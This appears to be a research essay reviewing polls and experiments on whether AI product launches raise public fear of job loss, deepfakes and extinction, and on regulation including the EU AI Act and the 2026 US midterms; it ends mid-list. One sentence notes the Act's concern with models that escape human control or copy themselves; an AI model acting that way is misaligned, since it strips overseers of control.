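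One-time surveys mostly find that people who know AI better view it more favourably. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024 and list experience with tools like ChatGPT among the main factors associated with concern about AI. In the earlier research they review, Germans who knew more about AI saw lower risks and more benefits, and another study linked experience with AI to support for self-driving cars and robotic surgery but not for autonomous weapons. Barisione, Rama and Marolla (2025), in *Between AI fear and digital agency*, surveyed 1,800 people and found that the technologically skilled saw less risk in generative AI, while unfamiliarity went with greater fear of what it might do to knowledge and public debate. These studies share the Danish panel's weakness, which is that people who like technology are more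 likely to learn about it.

Fear for one's own job follows a different pattern. In a survey at the end of 2025, American workers put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20% on average, whether or not they used it at work. Among users, fear rose with weekly hours of use and was concentrated among people who used AI for the central part of their job, such as programming. The same research found no significant effect of AI on job advertisements or layoffs in the occupations most exposed to it, so these workers were not simply reacting to layoffs around them. The Phoenix Center, an American think tank, reaches a similar conclusion about workers: "Familiarity does not breed comfort but brings the matter home".

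This looks like the opposite of the British result, in which using ChatGPT didn't change people's fears for their jobs. Selection could explain much of the difference, though here it would make heavy users look more worried rather than less. Programmers use AI for many hours because it programs well, which also gives them good reason to worry. A florist who uses it only for an occasional email has less reason to worry. Occupation could therefore produce both the heavy use and the fear. But use itself may also have had different effects. People who did three set tasks in 2023 learned that ChatGPT could help with an email, while people who hand their main work to a 2025 model for months learn how much of the job is left.

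In a survey of Danish firms, managers with extensive experience of AI were more likely than others to oppose regulating it, but also more likely to say that it concerned them.

### Seeing what AI can do without using it

Most people first encounter a new model through a video or a friend's description. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how this affects worry by showing a random half of its sample a new ability, as AIPI could have done with its GPT-4o videos.

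In the closest experiments, researchers told people about AI's abilities instead of demonstrating them. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Menon and Zhang (2025) gave 2,440 American adults different forecasts of when AI would transform the economy, ranging from 2026 to 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the forecasts made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but didn't meaningfully change when they expected job losses or how much they supported government help such as retraining.

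This experiment is weak evidence about the effect of demonstrations. Experts have made wrong forecasts about machines before, so readers can easily dismiss another one. A video of a machine doing their own job is harder to dismiss, so the experiment probably understates the effect of seeing a new ability. Information can also change what people believe without changing what they do. In another study by Humlum, telling Danish workers how experts rated ChatGPT's usefulness shifted their beliefs and their intentions to use it, but hardly changed how many started using it.

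One experiment directly compared the effects of information and personal experience. In early 2023, researchers hired American workers online for a short paid job, and 1,502 of them completed the final survey. The researchers randomly varied whether an algorithm or a human manager appeared to assign the work. They also varied the work. Some people classified mostly positive expert comments about AI, some classified mostly negative ones, and others classified comments about fashion. Several days later, they asked the workers in an apparently unrelated survey whether algorithms should replace officials in decisions such as granting parole or allocating food aid.

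Workers who believed that an algorithm had assigned their task were less satisfied and put in less effort, but their opinion of algorithms in government didn't change. Eight short comments about AI did change opinions, even among people who started with the opposite view. The effects were small. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* takes the findings as a sign that citizens are open to revising their views. The findings also suggest that people don't readily generalize from a personal encounter with AI unless somebody makes the connection for them. But being assigned a task by an algorithm is very different from chatting with ChatGPT, and the ChatGPT experiments did find changes in general opinions.

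The effect of a demonstration also depends on why a person is unworried. A contributor to *Some have delusional optimism about [...]*, a discussion on the internet forum LessWrong, compares AI demonstrations to the first test of an atomic bomb, which could have convinced people who doubted that such a weapon would work. But some people accept that AI could become dangerous and assume that no company or government would be foolish enough to let that happen. Showing them a more capable machine doesn't challenge that assumption. Arguments might. The speakers at the Harvard lecture in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* raised their audience's estimates of the risk without launching a product.

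### Familiarity against capability

The experiments suggest that using an AI product reassures people because they find it helpful and because they learn what it can't do. The second reason depends on the product being limited. The ChatGPT of 2023 made errors that a beginner could spot within an hour, and the British participants who had used it wrote more about AI's limitations afterwards. Users of a much better model have fewer such errors to notice, so each new launch may undo some of the reassurance people gained from the previous product.

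On this view, the British experiment might give a different result today. In the University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025), the researchers say that people may come to see more risk to their own jobs as AI becomes more powerful and companies use it more widely. The fears of heavy users at the end of 2025 are consistent with this having begun. But better models are also more helpful, and helpfulness may have been the stronger influence on the British participants, since the vast majority of those who used ChatGPT rated it as useful. Which effect is stronger now is an open question.

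Repeating the British experiment with two models would answer much of this question. Researchers could randomly assign people to an old model or a current one, have half of each group use it and the other half only watch a recording, and question everyone again a month later. If familiarity with AI makes people less worried and more capable models make them more worried, those who watched the current model should be the most worried and those who used the old one the least. Both models are cheap to run. The British experiment needed only about a thousand people for half an hour each, although a study with four groups would need several times as many people.

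## Do launches raise fear of catastrophe or of nearer harms?

In the British experiment, half an hour with ChatGPT had no significant effect on people's fears for their jobs, but it lowered the share who saw AI as a serious threat to humanity. A single figure for "concern about AI" can't show such differences. People who tell a pollster they worry about AI may be thinking of job loss, false information, misuse by criminals or governments, humans losing control of AI, or human extinction. Extinction, permanent loss of control, and misuse that causes mass death are catastrophic risks. The other fears concern nearer and smaller harms.

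### What a product can show about each fear

A woman who asks a video app for a clip of a flood in her street learns within minutes how easily anyone could fake a news report. She learns less about jobs, because she sees which tasks the app can do but not whether employers will pay fewer people to do them. She learns almost nothing about the risk of extinction. To infer that risk from the app, she would have to reason that progress will continue, that far more capable systems will follow, and that nobody will be able to control them. The app gives her some evidence that progress will continue, but very little that future systems will be uncontrollable.

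The table compares this with a spring 2026 YouGov survey of 1,099 Americans. The last column is a judgement, not a survey result.

| Fear | Very concerned | What a new chatbot or video app shows its users |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading fake video and audio | 63% | A convincing fake, made by the user |
| Less human oversight of decisions | 57% | Little, since such decisions happen out of sight |
| Replacement of human jobs | 45% | Which tasks the product can do |
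| Creation of harmful weapons | 44% | Almost nothing, since products usually refuse to help |
| The end of the human race | 18% | Almost nothing |

People most often fear the harm that AI products demonstrate best, and they least often fear extinction. This doesn't mean that the products cause these fears. Oversight is the second most common concern, even though people learn little about it from using chatbots.

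Changes over time provide a better test. If launches raise fear of the harms they demonstrate, OpenAI's video app Sora, released in September 2025, should have made more people afraid of fake video. The Grok scandal over sexualised images followed around New Year. Yet the share of Americans very concerned about deepfakes was 63% in both June 2025 and spring 2026. Each respondent in the later survey rated only some of the harms, so the comparison could have missed a rise of up to about 6 points, but a large increase is unlikely.

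In YouGov's polls, that share had risen earlier, from 58% in March 2025 to 63% in June, and ChatGPT's new image generator came out between the two. However, the shares very concerned about dependence on technology, declining creativity and less face-to-face contact also rose by 5 points each. An image generator should have raised concern about fakes more than concern about less face-to-face contact. The even rise looks more like a general change of mood, or a June sample that happened to include more worried people, than an effect of the launch.

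### Fear of extinction since 2023

YouGov has the longest American series on the fear closest to AI safety. It asks how concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". It asked 20,810 adults in April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and 1,989 that November (YouGov, 2023). The later surveys for which YouGov gives a sample size reached about 1,100 people each. MarketingProfs, a marketing website, reported the results from late 2024.

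| Interviews | Very or somewhat concerned | Large launches since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% | – |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% | None |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 36% | GPT-4o |
| March 2025 | 37% | DeepSeek R1 |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% | ChatGPT's image generator |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 45% | GPT-5, Sora |

Chance alone can produce a difference of about 5 points between two samples of 1,100 with YouGov's weighting. The fall to 36% and the recovery to 45% were both larger. But after three years of launches, fear of extinction was no more common than in April 2023.

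The fall happened while many people were trying chatbots for the first time, so it fits the idea that using AI calms this particular fear. It also fits a simpler explanation, that the warnings of spring 2023 had faded from the news. YouGov first asked the question twelve days after the open letter that called for a pause in training, so the series may have started near a peak.

The series also can't show whether ChatGPT's launch raised the fear of extinction, because it began four months after the launch. British data go further back. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports a sudden rise, after six years of tracking, in the share of Britons who named AI as a top threat to human survival. The survey came after both ChatGPT's launch and the May 2023 statement on extinction, which YouGov mentions as background, so it can't separate their effects. The AIMS finding that Americans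 felt more threatened by AI in 2023 than in 2021 can't separate them either.

By September 2026, fear of AI ending humanity had split along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows the figure rising from 42% in 2023 to 61% in the new survey among liberals, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. Launches explain this difference poorly, as they do the party split in Pew's figures, unless the two groups draw different lessons from the same product.

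In that month's Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival (38% very and 35% somewhat). YouGov's figure six months earlier, in the spring, was 45%, but the 28-point gap can't be read as a rise in concern because people can more easily worry that AI "could potentially threaten" survival than that it "will cause the end" of humanity. YouGov also offered a "not sure" option, which 18% chose, and excluding them would raise its figure to about 55%. The rest of the gap could come from the wording, the methods or a real rise after the summer's incidents, and Quinnipiac has no earlier result for this question that would help separate these explanations.

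### Few people rank extinction by AI first

In April 2023, the same month as YouGov's 46% result, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 American adults to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction from a list. It estimated that only 4% of the public would choose AI, compared with 42% for nuclear war and 8% for a pandemic. Asteroids and climate change also ranked above AI.

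Both results can be true, since someone can worry about AI and still think nuclear war is the greater danger. But agreeing with a worry that a pollster suggests takes much less conviction than ranking it first. Rethink Priorities points out that "concerned" in YouGov's question could mean that people think extinction by AI is likely, that they think it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it. When Rethink Priorities asked about these separately, the numbers were lower. It estimated that 9% of adults thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within ten years and 22% within fifty, while 72% worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives. Worry was also more closely related to expecting AI to do more harm than good overall than to expecting extinction.

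The gap between belief and priority was still there three years later. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters. 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, and 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Only about 2% did both, since 25% thought extinction likely but didn't put AI in their top two. So roughly two thirds of the voters who ranked AI highly didn't think extinction likely and must have had other reasons, such as jobs. The title is a little unfair to the 25%, who may care about extinction but put more immediate problems, such as paying the rent, first.

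### Fear for jobs

Far more people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Their share rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026 in Pew Research Center's surveys. The increase came from people who had been unsure or had expected little difference, while the share who expect more jobs stayed at 5%. Pew asked what people expect, not how much it worries them, so the 71% isn't directly comparable with YouGov's 45% for extinction.

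People are much less worried about their own jobs. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 64% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, 41% of workers expected it to do so in their own industry, and 36% of workers were concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay. The last figure is close to the 35% of July 2023, even though chatbots have become far more capable since. It may have dipped in between, because MarketingProfs reported that 72% of respondents were not concerned in late 2024, leaving at most 28% who were. These figures may include people without jobs, however. Quinnipiac, which asks whether AI might make a person's job obsolete, found a rise between 2025 and 2026. The two pollsters ask different questions, but their conflicting results make it hard to be sure that personal fear has grown at all.

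Workers' expectations of job losses in their own industry have changed a lot, though not in step with launches. The share who expected losses fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, a period that included the launches of DeepSeek's R1 and ChatGPT's image generator. Fear of extinction rose over roughly the same months.

In spring 2026, 74% of Americans said that neither they nor anyone they knew had lost work or pay to AI, so most people's expectations about jobs can't come from seeing such losses firsthand. They more likely come from news, forecasts and people's own experience of what chatbots can do. Britons are similarly pessimistic. According to King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), six in ten think AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates. Nearly as many agree with a prediction by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic,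 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. The pollster gave respondents this prediction, so their agreement doesn't show that Amodei persuaded them.

### Do arguments move people more than products do?

If AI products give people little reason to think about extinction, those who fear it probably got the idea from an argument. The Harvard survey is a small test of how much an argument can change people's views. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, present the case of his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Soares and Kestin wrote *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so Soares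 was measuring the effect of his own talk.

Survey respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies could proceed largely unimpeded. Of the 89 people whose answers the researchers could match, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer. The mean rose by only 6 points, though the median moved from the 40–60% bracket to the 60–80% bracket.

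Newcomers to the subject moved most:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This pattern fits the idea that the arguments themselves changed people's minds, since experts had presumably heard them before. Politeness towards the speaker would be less likely to vary with familiarity. But the groups were tiny, and the fall among the experts comes from two people. The audience was also self-selected and unusually worried to begin with. Its median estimate before the talk was about ten times the 5% median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. People who wouldn't attend such a talk might react differently, and nobody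 asked the audience again a month later to see whether the change lasted.

Randomised experiments avoid some of these problems. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Participants saw five news items about extinction, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that only the content would differ. The items about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. A few news items can therefore raise this fear, at least for the length of a survey. The increase is modest, as if one person in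 four had moved up a point, and on a ten-point scale it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, as some critics of AI companies argue, and found no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction. The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, found no such effect. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophic ones. Their ratings of the two kinds of risk also formed separate clusters, which supports treating them as different fears.

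These results are evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among AI's dangers. They are weaker evidence about how newspapers and parliaments divide their attention. A person can rate both dangers as serious on a questionnaire, but front-page space and committee hearings are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments do not settle whether talk of extinction affects funding and institutional priorities.

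People can also believe an argument without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that jobs and the safety of children had the most potential to mobilise them, while extinction had the least in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and engage more with dangers they can relate to their own lives. A ranking of messages can't show which of these explanations is right. The researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, which could bias them but also gives them a reason to find out which messages work. Their result also reflects poorly on the message that many campaigners use when they talk about extinction.

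### Which fears follow launches, and which follow other events?

The best causal evidence that a product can raise a fear comes from Noy and Zhang's experiment, in which professionals became more worried about their occupations after using ChatGPT, though only briefly. Expectations of job losses have grown since 2024, but the growth fits economic news and accumulated experience of AI better than it fits any one release. Fear of fake images and video didn't visibly rise after Sora's launch, even though it is the fear most likely to follow a launch, since the product itself demonstrates the danger.

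The evidence suggests that arguments raise fear of extinction more than products do. Headlines and a lecture raised this fear, while using ChatGPT lowered it. A launch may still contribute by bringing a larger audience to the people who make these arguments. However, nobody has compared a product and an argument in the same experiment, and current models might frighten people more than ChatGPT did in 2023.

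Incidents can also draw attention that arguments don't. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the open letter and the statement on extinction. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release, when the press reported that a teenager had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot.

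The warnings and incidents of 2026 coincided with more polls showing widespread fear of catastrophe. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of public warnings. But in Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own.

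## Does concern lead to demand for regulation, and do officials respond?

A launch can lead to a law through public opinion if it makes people more worried, the worried people want rules and care enough for politicians to notice, and the politicians then pass something. A launch can also lead to a law without most of these steps. For example, a member of parliament who tries ChatGPT at home may decide that it needs regulating before any constituents have written to her.

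There is strong evidence that Americans want AI regulated and that many more politicians took up the subject in 2023, but very little on whether public demand led them to do so.

### Most Americans wanted rules before ChatGPT

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of Americans said that companies developing AI should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development, and 9% were opposed. Because the question mentioned a drawback, this result is more convincing than the 91% who called it important to "establish guardrails", a phrase almost nobody could object to.

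AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, questioned 2,140 adults in the same week. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to give high priority to protecting American workers. Respondents did not have to choose between the two.

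People differ on how drastic the rules should be. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% of respondents said they should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% said they should slow down.

High support for AI regulation in 2026 doesn't show that consumer launches raised it. In 2018 the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe found that 82% of Americans agreed that robots or AI should be carefully managed. That wording is vague, but agreement was already so high that it had little room to rise.

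Questions that pollsters asked both before and after ChatGPT's release would be better evidence, but there are few of them. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked people in late 2022 what would make them more comfortable with AI, and 62% chose laws and regulation. Two years later, 72% did. Both surveys had more than 3,000 respondents, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. However, people who say laws would reassure them may not want new ones, and much besides product launches happened between the surveys. The American AIMS survey found more support in 2023 than in 2021 for banning technology that might make AI sentient, but few politicians have proposed such a ban.

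Support for regulation therefore probably grew after ChatGPT's launch, though it was already high. Nobody has measured how much of the growth the launch caused.

### Do worried people want more regulation?

People who see more risk in AI tend to support stricter rules. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) compared individuals in the 2023 AIMS survey. Perceived risk predicted support for both slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems, as did trust in government. People who trusted AI companies or the technology itself were less supportive of restrictions.

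The survey measured fears and policy views at the same time, so it can't show which came first. Someone who favours regulating most industries may be more likely to call AI dangerous. The British experiment with ChatGPT comes closer to showing cause. People who had just used it were less afraid for humanity and less supportive of government limits on AI. This is consistent with one leading to the other, but using a helpful tool might have changed each separately.

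Fear for jobs seems to have less effect on policy views, judging by Menon and Zhang's experiment with forecasts of AI progress.

The finding about trust in government is harder to reconcile with later polls. According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in February 2026. If people had to trust the government to want regulation, Democrats' support for it should have fallen. Yet in AP-NORC's September poll, 76% of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans. Many Democrats probably want rules but doubt that the Trump administration will write good ones. In 2023, when a Democrat was president, the link between trusting the government and wanting it to regulate may partly have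 reflected party loyalty.

### Has politics taken over from products?

Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI in every Pew Research Center survey from 2021 until June 2025, when the parties were level. A year later, the share was 7 points higher among Democrats. Confidence in government and in AI companies also shifted along party lines, as the table shows in per cent.

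| | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI, 2024 to 2026 | 70 to 61 | 54 to 74 |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, 2024 to 2026 | 60 to 53 | 59 to 65 |

The change in confidence in government is to be expected after a change of president, but the leading AI companies were mostly the same in both years. Even so, Democrats and Republicans went from distrusting the companies equally in 2024 to being 12 points apart in 2026. Americans may have come to associate AI companies with Trump, whose guests at the 2025 inauguration included several heads of technology firms.

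Since 2023, the shifts in concern associated with party have been larger than any that anyone has linked to a product. Politics can't explain the earlier jump, though, because the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% to 46% between 2021 and 2023, when a Democrat was president throughout.

The people in each party also change from year to year. If voters who like technology moved towards the Republicans around the 2024 election, Republican concern would have fallen and Democratic concern risen without anyone changing their mind about AI. Pew could check this, because many of its panel members have answered its surveys in several different years.

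The partisan split is narrower on what government should do. Labow reports that similar shares of Republicans and Democrats gave high priority to human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation, but that they differed more on environmental harm and competition with other countries. Republicans and Democrats who want the same safeguards could still disagree over a bill if one party's leaders endorse it.

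### AI hardly decided votes in November 2026

Politicians can ignore a popular policy if it doesn't affect how people vote. Before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, AI ranked near the bottom of voters' priorities whenever pollsters made them choose. In Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), 1% of likely voters in contested districts named AI as the top priority for Congress. In July, for *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026), Pew Research Center asked 2,779 registered voters to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss. Economic issues came first with 29%, and fewer than 4% mentioned AI.

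The result was the same after the vote. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, found AI last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, leaving about three in ten for all other issues combined.

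Many more people name AI as an important issue when they can name as many issues as they like. In an AP-NORC survey of 8–12 October, 35% counted it among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy and 64% for the war with Iran, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The 35% who named AI are a large share, but most of them evidently cared more about something else.

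Voters who did care about AI had little reason to favor one party over the other. In October, ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) asked Americans which party they trusted more on each of 13 issues. On AI, 26% chose the Democrats, 19% the Republicans and 49% neither, the largest share choosing "neither" on any issue. Corruption in government was second, at 41%.

Yet AI did appear on some ballots, in the form of data centres. Mills reports that the side opposed to development won 40 of 41 local contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped builders. These towns aren't typical, because such measures tend to reach the ballot in places that already have a dispute. But EconoTimes also cites a national Quinnipiac poll in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community. CBS News' *Data centers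 were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes data centres as a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one.

As with the wider opposition to data centres, little of this looks like a response to consumer launches. In Buchanan's focus groups, people told that data centres power services such as Netflix replied that those services already worked well enough. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, thought voters felt that "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control" and were not angry about any single thing AI had done.

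The local votes show that low salience need not prevent regulation. When a town votes directly on a data centre, everyone who turns out decides the question, including people who would never have mentioned AI to a pollster. Members of Congress face no such vote on safety standards. Cygnal's respondents weren't indifferent, though, since they put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies when asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on.

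### Local officials changed their minds between 2022 and 2023

The best evidence about officials comes from *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). CivicPulse, a non-profit that surveys American officials, questioned random samples of elected county, town and township officials. It surveyed 524 in spring 2022 and a separate 504 in May and June 2023, asking both groups the same questions about AI.

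| Per cent of local officials | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI | 56 | 74 |
| – Republicans | 43 | 68 |
| – Democrats | 75 | 84 |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35 | 55 |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37 | 22 |

Chance can't explain the 18-point rise in support for regulation, which is about six standard errors in samples of this size. A change in the samples' party balance can't explain it either, because the second sample had slightly more Republicans, who are less supportive of regulation. Republicans accounted for about 14 of the 18 points because their support rose the most and they made up more than half of the respondents.

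Hatz and colleagues also asked officials about 15 specific policies. With both years combined, 80% thought stricter data privacy rules would benefit the country, and 72% favoured regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. Only a universal basic income met strong opposition, with 58% against. Each official saw just five of the policies, so a simple comparison between years would use about 170 answers from each year for each policy, too few to reliably detect a change of less than about 15 points. The general question about regulation is much better evidence of change.

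More than half of the officials, again in both years combined, felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought it unlikely that their local government would have to make any in the next few years. For most of them, supporting AI regulation meant supporting action by someone else. Hatz and colleagues argue that the officials' views still matter because local rules can spread to higher levels of government, as when Seattle's AI guidelines influenced Washington state law.

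Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other influences between the two surveys. The second survey came after many of the same events as Pew's August survey of the public, so it has the same problem. They still think it reasonable to expect further large jumps in support for regulation as AI advances, but one jump is weak evidence for that. Public concern in Pew's surveys also rose once, in 2023, and then stayed level as several much more capable models were released.

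### ChatGPT and the European Union's AI Act

The European Union was already writing a law on AI when ChatGPT appeared, so the law's drafts show what changed afterwards. The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. A program for screening job applicants would count as high-risk and face strict requirements, while a spam filter would face almost none. A model like the one behind ChatGPT doesn't fit this scheme because it can be used for many purposes, from screening applicants to writing poems.

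National governments noticed the gap before ChatGPT launched. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency of the Council, where the governments negotiate, proposed that general-purpose systems should not automatically fall under the law. The French presidency reversed this in May 2022 and proposed duties for those that might be put to high-risk uses. The Council adopted the French approach on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's launch, but the text was dated 25 November. The text left the details to a later Commission decision.

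The European Parliament's version, adopted in June 2023, went much further. Companies that make foundation models, the large models that many products run on, would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy before selling the models. Makers of generative systems would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

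The negotiators agreed the final law in December 2023. It sets two levels of duties for providers of general-purpose models. Every provider must supply technical documentation, follow a copyright policy and summarise its training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must test these models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The law's introductory text mentions models that help people build weapons, escape human control or copy themselves. The law therefore came to address catastrophic risk as well as its original concerns, such as the use of AI in job applications and credit scores.

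General-purpose AI was already on Europe's agenda before ChatGPT, but the law became much more demanding after the chatbot's launch. Parliament's negotiators had not yet decided their position when it launched, and they wrote duties for the models themselves into the law. Without ChatGPT, the Commission might have quietly settled those details a year or two after the law took effect.

It is harder to credit European public opinion with this. In April 2023, a group of members of the European Parliament working on the law published a letter promising rules specifically for foundation models. They were responding to the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause, parts of which they found too alarmist. The letter shows politicians reacting to the technology and to other people's warnings about it.

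### More bills, but from a low starting point

Stanford University's *AI Index* counted 2,175 mentions of AI in legislative proceedings around the world in 2023, up from 1,247 in 2022. According to Hatz and colleagues, members of the US Congress proposed 181 bills related to AI in 2023, up from 88 the year before, and state legislators introduced 191, an increase of 440%. That increase implies about 35 state bills in 2022.

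The American comparison exaggerates the change because 2022 was a slow year for introducing bills. Members of Congress introduce more bills in the first year of each two-year Congress, in this case 2023. Texas and three other states hold regular sessions only in odd years, so their legislators could introduce few bills, if any, in 2022. A comparison with 2021 would be fairer. Even so, the calendar is unlikely to explain a fivefold rise in the states.

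Politicians can introduce a bill with little effort and may get a headline for it. Only 14 of the 191 state bills became law in 2023, most of them on narrow subjects such as faked videos in political advertising or police use of AI. Congress passed no comprehensive law. The number of bills is therefore good evidence of political attention to AI but not of regulation, although some states went on to regulate frontier developers in 2025 and 2026.

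### Could all this have happened without the public?

A sceptic could argue that public opinion caused none of these changes. On this view, companies, campaigners, scientists and officials argued among themselves and wrote the rules, while the public grew more worried for the same reasons.

The European case gives the sceptic a good deal of support, because the main actors had aims that did not depend on public opinion. OpenAI was lobbying EU officials before ChatGPT existed. In September 2022 it argued that GPT-3, an earlier model, was not in itself high-risk, according to documents that *Time* published in June 2023. The Future of Life Institute was pressing for the opposite. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for foundation models with codes of conduct. France and Germany each had a promising AI company to protect, and the French one, Mistral, had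 a former digital minister as an adviser.

American officials also seem to have felt little pressure from voters. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) surveyed senior congressional staff in spring 2026, and only 6% put AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters. Any members of Congress working on AI bills that spring were probably not doing so because of voter pressure.

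Politicians may also influence public opinion. Hatz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people tend to adopt their own party leaders' position on issues that divide the parties. The order of events in 2023 doesn't show which group influenced the other. Local officials had already shifted by May and June, two months before Pew found the rise in public concern, but Morning Consult had found a fall in optimism by April.

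But lobbying alone doesn't explain why the side that wanted regulation gained strength when it did. Companies and campaigners had argued over general-purpose models throughout 2022, and the resulting text was cautious and postponed the hard decisions. Within seven months of the launch, Parliament had voted for much tougher rules, and most of them survived resistance from the EU's three largest economies.

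The political scientist Pepper Culpepper's work on "quiet politics" offers a possible explanation. Businesses tend to get their way on technical subjects that the public ignores, but have more difficulty once those subjects are in the news. A launch could therefore weaken companies' position even if average concern stayed the same, because politicians have more to gain from standing up to a company when they expect the public to notice. Public attention would then have a real but limited influence on what politicians were willing to do.

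If Culpepper's explanation is right, pollsters have been measuring the wrong thing, because a law's chances would depend less on how many people worry about AI than on whether people are paying attention in the weeks when legislators decide. Nobody tracked that attention through the European negotiations, so the explanation fits the events but hasn't been tested. Political spending in the United States fits it too. Leading the Future, a political network whose backers include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in funding in August 2025, and its affiliated groups supported candidates from both parties. Mills reports that the network wanted to shape the political environment for AI regulation. It began more than a year before an election in which hardly anyone based their vote on AI.

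## Do AI companies choose launch dates strategically?

If a law's chances depend on how closely the public is following AI when legislators decide, then a company that picks the day of a launch has some influence over lawmaking, whether or not it wants any. But people who call a launch date "strategic" can mean quite different things:

- The company timed the launch against a rival, to spoil the rival's announcement or to avoid being beaten to the market.
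- It timed the launch to suit investors or the season, for instance before a share sale or Christmas.
- It timed the launch to influence what the public and lawmakers think about the risks of AI.

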